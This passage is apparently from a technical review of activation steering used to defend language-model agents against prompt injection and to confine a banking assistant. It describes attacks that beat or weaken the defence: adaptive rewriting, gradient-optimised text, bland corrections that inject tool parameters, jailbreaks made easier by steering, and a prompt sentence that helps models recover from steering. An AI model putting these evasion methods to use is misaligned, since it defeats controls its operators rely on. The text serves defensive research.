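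4. Check that separate parts of the data give similar directions, and that d still works on a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
5. On new attacks, check that subtracting d makes the model follow fewer hidden instructions and that adding d makes it follow more, while the model continues to do its ordinary work.

The last check matters because a direction that distinguishes attacks from other text may not affect whether they succeed. One candidate direction separated the two cleanly, yet about 30% of attacks succeeded with or without it. By contrast, adding the chosen direction to Llama 3.1 8B raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. This half of the test was not possible on Gemma 4 31B because the model already followed every hidden instruction.

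While the agent runs, the edit is

h' = ‖h‖ (h − sd) / ‖h − sd‖,

where s sets the strength. If h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and s = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5), which has the original length of 5.

CounterSteer subtracts a direction that marks text the model treats as an instruction. It edits only retrieved text, because subtracting the direction from the user's message would probably weaken legitimate requests too. It edits every token of the retrieved text, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

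The table's first results column covers attacks on single requests and shows a range where Russinovich tested several kinds of attack. The second covers 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks.

| Model | Single-request attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94% |
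| Qwen3 30B | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 93% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

Russinovich also compared CounterSteer with three prompt-based defences. On GPT-OSS, 27% to 42% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against these defences, compared with 9% against CounterSteer. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the prompts did better than CounterSteer, letting through 0.6% of attacks, but it reduced the model's performance on harmless tasks by 27%.

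Fixed attacks are a lenient test because a real attacker can adjust to the defence. A program that rewrote each attack over six rounds succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-OSS with no defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. For Qwen3, the rates were 73% and 18.8%. The prompt-based defences largely failed against this attack. On GPT-OSS with CounterSteer, rewriting raised the success rate only slightly, from 14.7% to 17.5%.

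Another attacker knew the exact direction and strength and used the defended model's gradients to optimise the text, but succeeded in only 2 of 52 episodes. Russinovich did not test text optimised to have a small component along d. Gemma and GLM had no adaptive tests, a significant gap given how much BarrierSteer's results against adaptive attacks varied between models.

### Values chosen by the attacker

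CounterSteer resists some attacks only partly. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but takes one of its values from the attacker's text. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each such attack on GPT-OSS. At least one wording worked for 13 of 18 samples with CounterSteer, and for all 18 with no defence. For attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool, at least one wording worked for only 3 of 18 samples with CounterSteer.

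CounterSteer reduced the success rate of individual attempts at parameter manipulation from 71% to 30%. The most successful wordings were bland corrections that claimed no special authority. SecAlign, a fine-tuned defence, failed on only 1 of 18 samples, though it had been trained on the same kinds of wording.

The model seems to make this mistake while writing, after it has read the attack. Linear classifiers predicted from the injected text whether an attack would succeed barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, which rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 when the model wrote the attacker's value. In successful attacks, the model typically quoted the attacker's sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. Russinovich also tried steering the generated tokens, but the search still found a working attack for 11 of the 18 samples.

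The disguised request for a poem resembles parameter manipulation more than a takeover, because it puts forbidden content into an ordinary template. It also comes in the customer's own message, which CounterSteer does not edit. Editing customers' messages would require a different direction, one for off-topic requests, and might make the answers worse. When Russinovich placed test questions inside edited text, GPT-OSS solved as many mathematics problems as before, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points and its instruction-following score by 15.2.

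### Edits that weaken other defences

Steering that works as intended can still make a model easier to attack. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models of up to eight billion parameters to stop refusing harmless questions. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks succeeded much more often, even with methods designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when developers steer a model for harmless purposes. The attackers in that study could only send text and had no access to the steering.

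A bank that used steering to reduce over-refusal could therefore get good results on plain off-topic questions and worse results on disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé found a related problem when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. The models followed relevant documents more faithfully, but they were also more easily misled by irrelevant or false text. An assistant that looks up fees in the bank's documents might have the same weakness.

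### Caps in other languages

A limit can also fail when an honest customer writes in a language the developer did not use to set it. Lu and colleagues calibrated their activation caps in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris found the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Averaged over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, the model's default state was above the English cap's threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. It tended to be further below in languages with less text on the web.

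The cap raises any state whose dot product with the axis is below the threshold, whatever the reason. Suppose the threshold is 5 and ordinary answers average 5.5 in English and 3 in Swahili. The cap leaves the average English state unchanged but raises the average Swahili state by 2. If most Swahili states are close to their average, the cap changes the state at nearly every token of a Swahili answer, although it was meant to leave ordinary answers mostly alone. Yoo and colleagues measured only the positions of the states, so it is unclear how much the cap would worsen the answers.

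The direction of the axis also varies by language. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while the axes from two English runs had a cosine of 0.969. Moving a Swahili state by 2 along the English axis therefore moves it by 0.76 along the Swahili axis.

This mattered less in practice than one would expect from the geometry. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while a jailbreak told it to play an amoral character. The strongest steering towards the default character cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Where using a language's own axis instead of the English one made a statistically significant difference, the rate changed by only about two percentage points. A bank might therefore keep the English axis at first and correct the thresholds.

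To recalibrate, the bank would generate ordinary and role-played answers in each language, compute their dot products with the axis at every capped layer, and choose a new percentile. It would then repeat the safety and ability tests. Five languages and eight layers would require 40 thresholds, and the software would have to identify each message's language, which is difficult when customers mix two.

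Each language may need fewer than the original 912,000 responses. Using only 30 roles and 50 questions, Yoo and colleagues found an English axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, but they did not test whether such a small sample also gives a reliable threshold. Good examples are harder to collect in some languages. The model fully adopted the requested role in 82% of answers in the languages with the most web text, but only 38% in those with the least.

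Recalibration may also leave less protection in those languages. Yoo and colleagues measured how far harmful answers lay from ordinary ones along the English axis, as a share of the typical length of a hidden state. The average distance was 0.080 for two high-resource languages and 0.057 for three low-resource ones. With less space between the two kinds of answer, any threshold would either let through more harmful answers or edit more ordinary ones.

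Changing the task can cause similar trouble within one language, as Meek and colleagues found when they moved their caps from programming to everyday text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors derived from prompts about style. The vectors had much weaker effects when the model wrote summaries or emails.

### Layers that counteract an edit

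Later layers can cancel an edit made at one layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model's reading of happiness in a story at a single layer. The effect was visible at that layer but disappeared within the next few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When the researchers steered eight successive layers, the effect lasted to the output.

Suppose a cap raises a state's banking score from 2 to 5, and each later layer removes 30% of whatever remains of the increase. After four layers, only 0.72 of the 3 added points remains. If the software applies the same cap at each layer, it adds back the missing 0.9 every time and the score stays at 5. This may be why Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

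Editing more layers usually means a larger edit in total, which might explain the better results. *PIVOT* (2026) controlled for this by comparing edits at 12 layers with a single-layer edit of comparable total size. The 12 smaller edits worked better for every teaching technique it steered the model to use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) likewise edits successive layers to stop the state from returning to its original path.

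Researchers often call this counteraction self-repair, which suggests that the model responds to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing parts are already active in the unedited model, and that deleting a component reveals their effect. If so, a developer may be able to measure the opposition before choosing which layers to edit.

### Recovery partway through an answer

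A model can also overcome steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated concepts. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability but began writing about body positions. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

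Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and none of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These rates depend on the strength of the steering, which the researchers set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Much weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering produced incoherent text. The count also doesn't include replies that drifted back to the subject without an open restart.

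To recover, a model must detect that its answer is off topic and then stay on topic. Detection seems to require only the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and these restarts nearly always improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of its restarts succeeded.

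To study the second part, they scored how relevant the model's continuation was while steering remained on. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant earlier text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. Detecting steering does not seem to be enough to resist it, since *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report steering and found that they became easier to steer.

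The strongest evidence that users can get around an edit by changing the prompt comes from McKenzie and colleagues. They added a sentence telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself wandering. With the steering still on, successful recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B, meaning returns to the user's question, rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. If a customer asked BankHelper for a poem, the same kind of recovery would mean writing the poem despite the steering.

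McKenzie and colleagues edited only one layer and did not test whether editing several would prevent recovery. With one edited layer, the later layers can partly restore the original subject, and the restored words then become part of the input for each new token. Edits at several layers would counter that restoration repeatedly, so a restarted answer would probably go off topic again more often. The words that prompted the restart would remain in the text, however, so the model might still begin one. When steering is meant only to produce an apology, the bank's software could end the reply as soon as the apology is complete, before the model can restart its answer.
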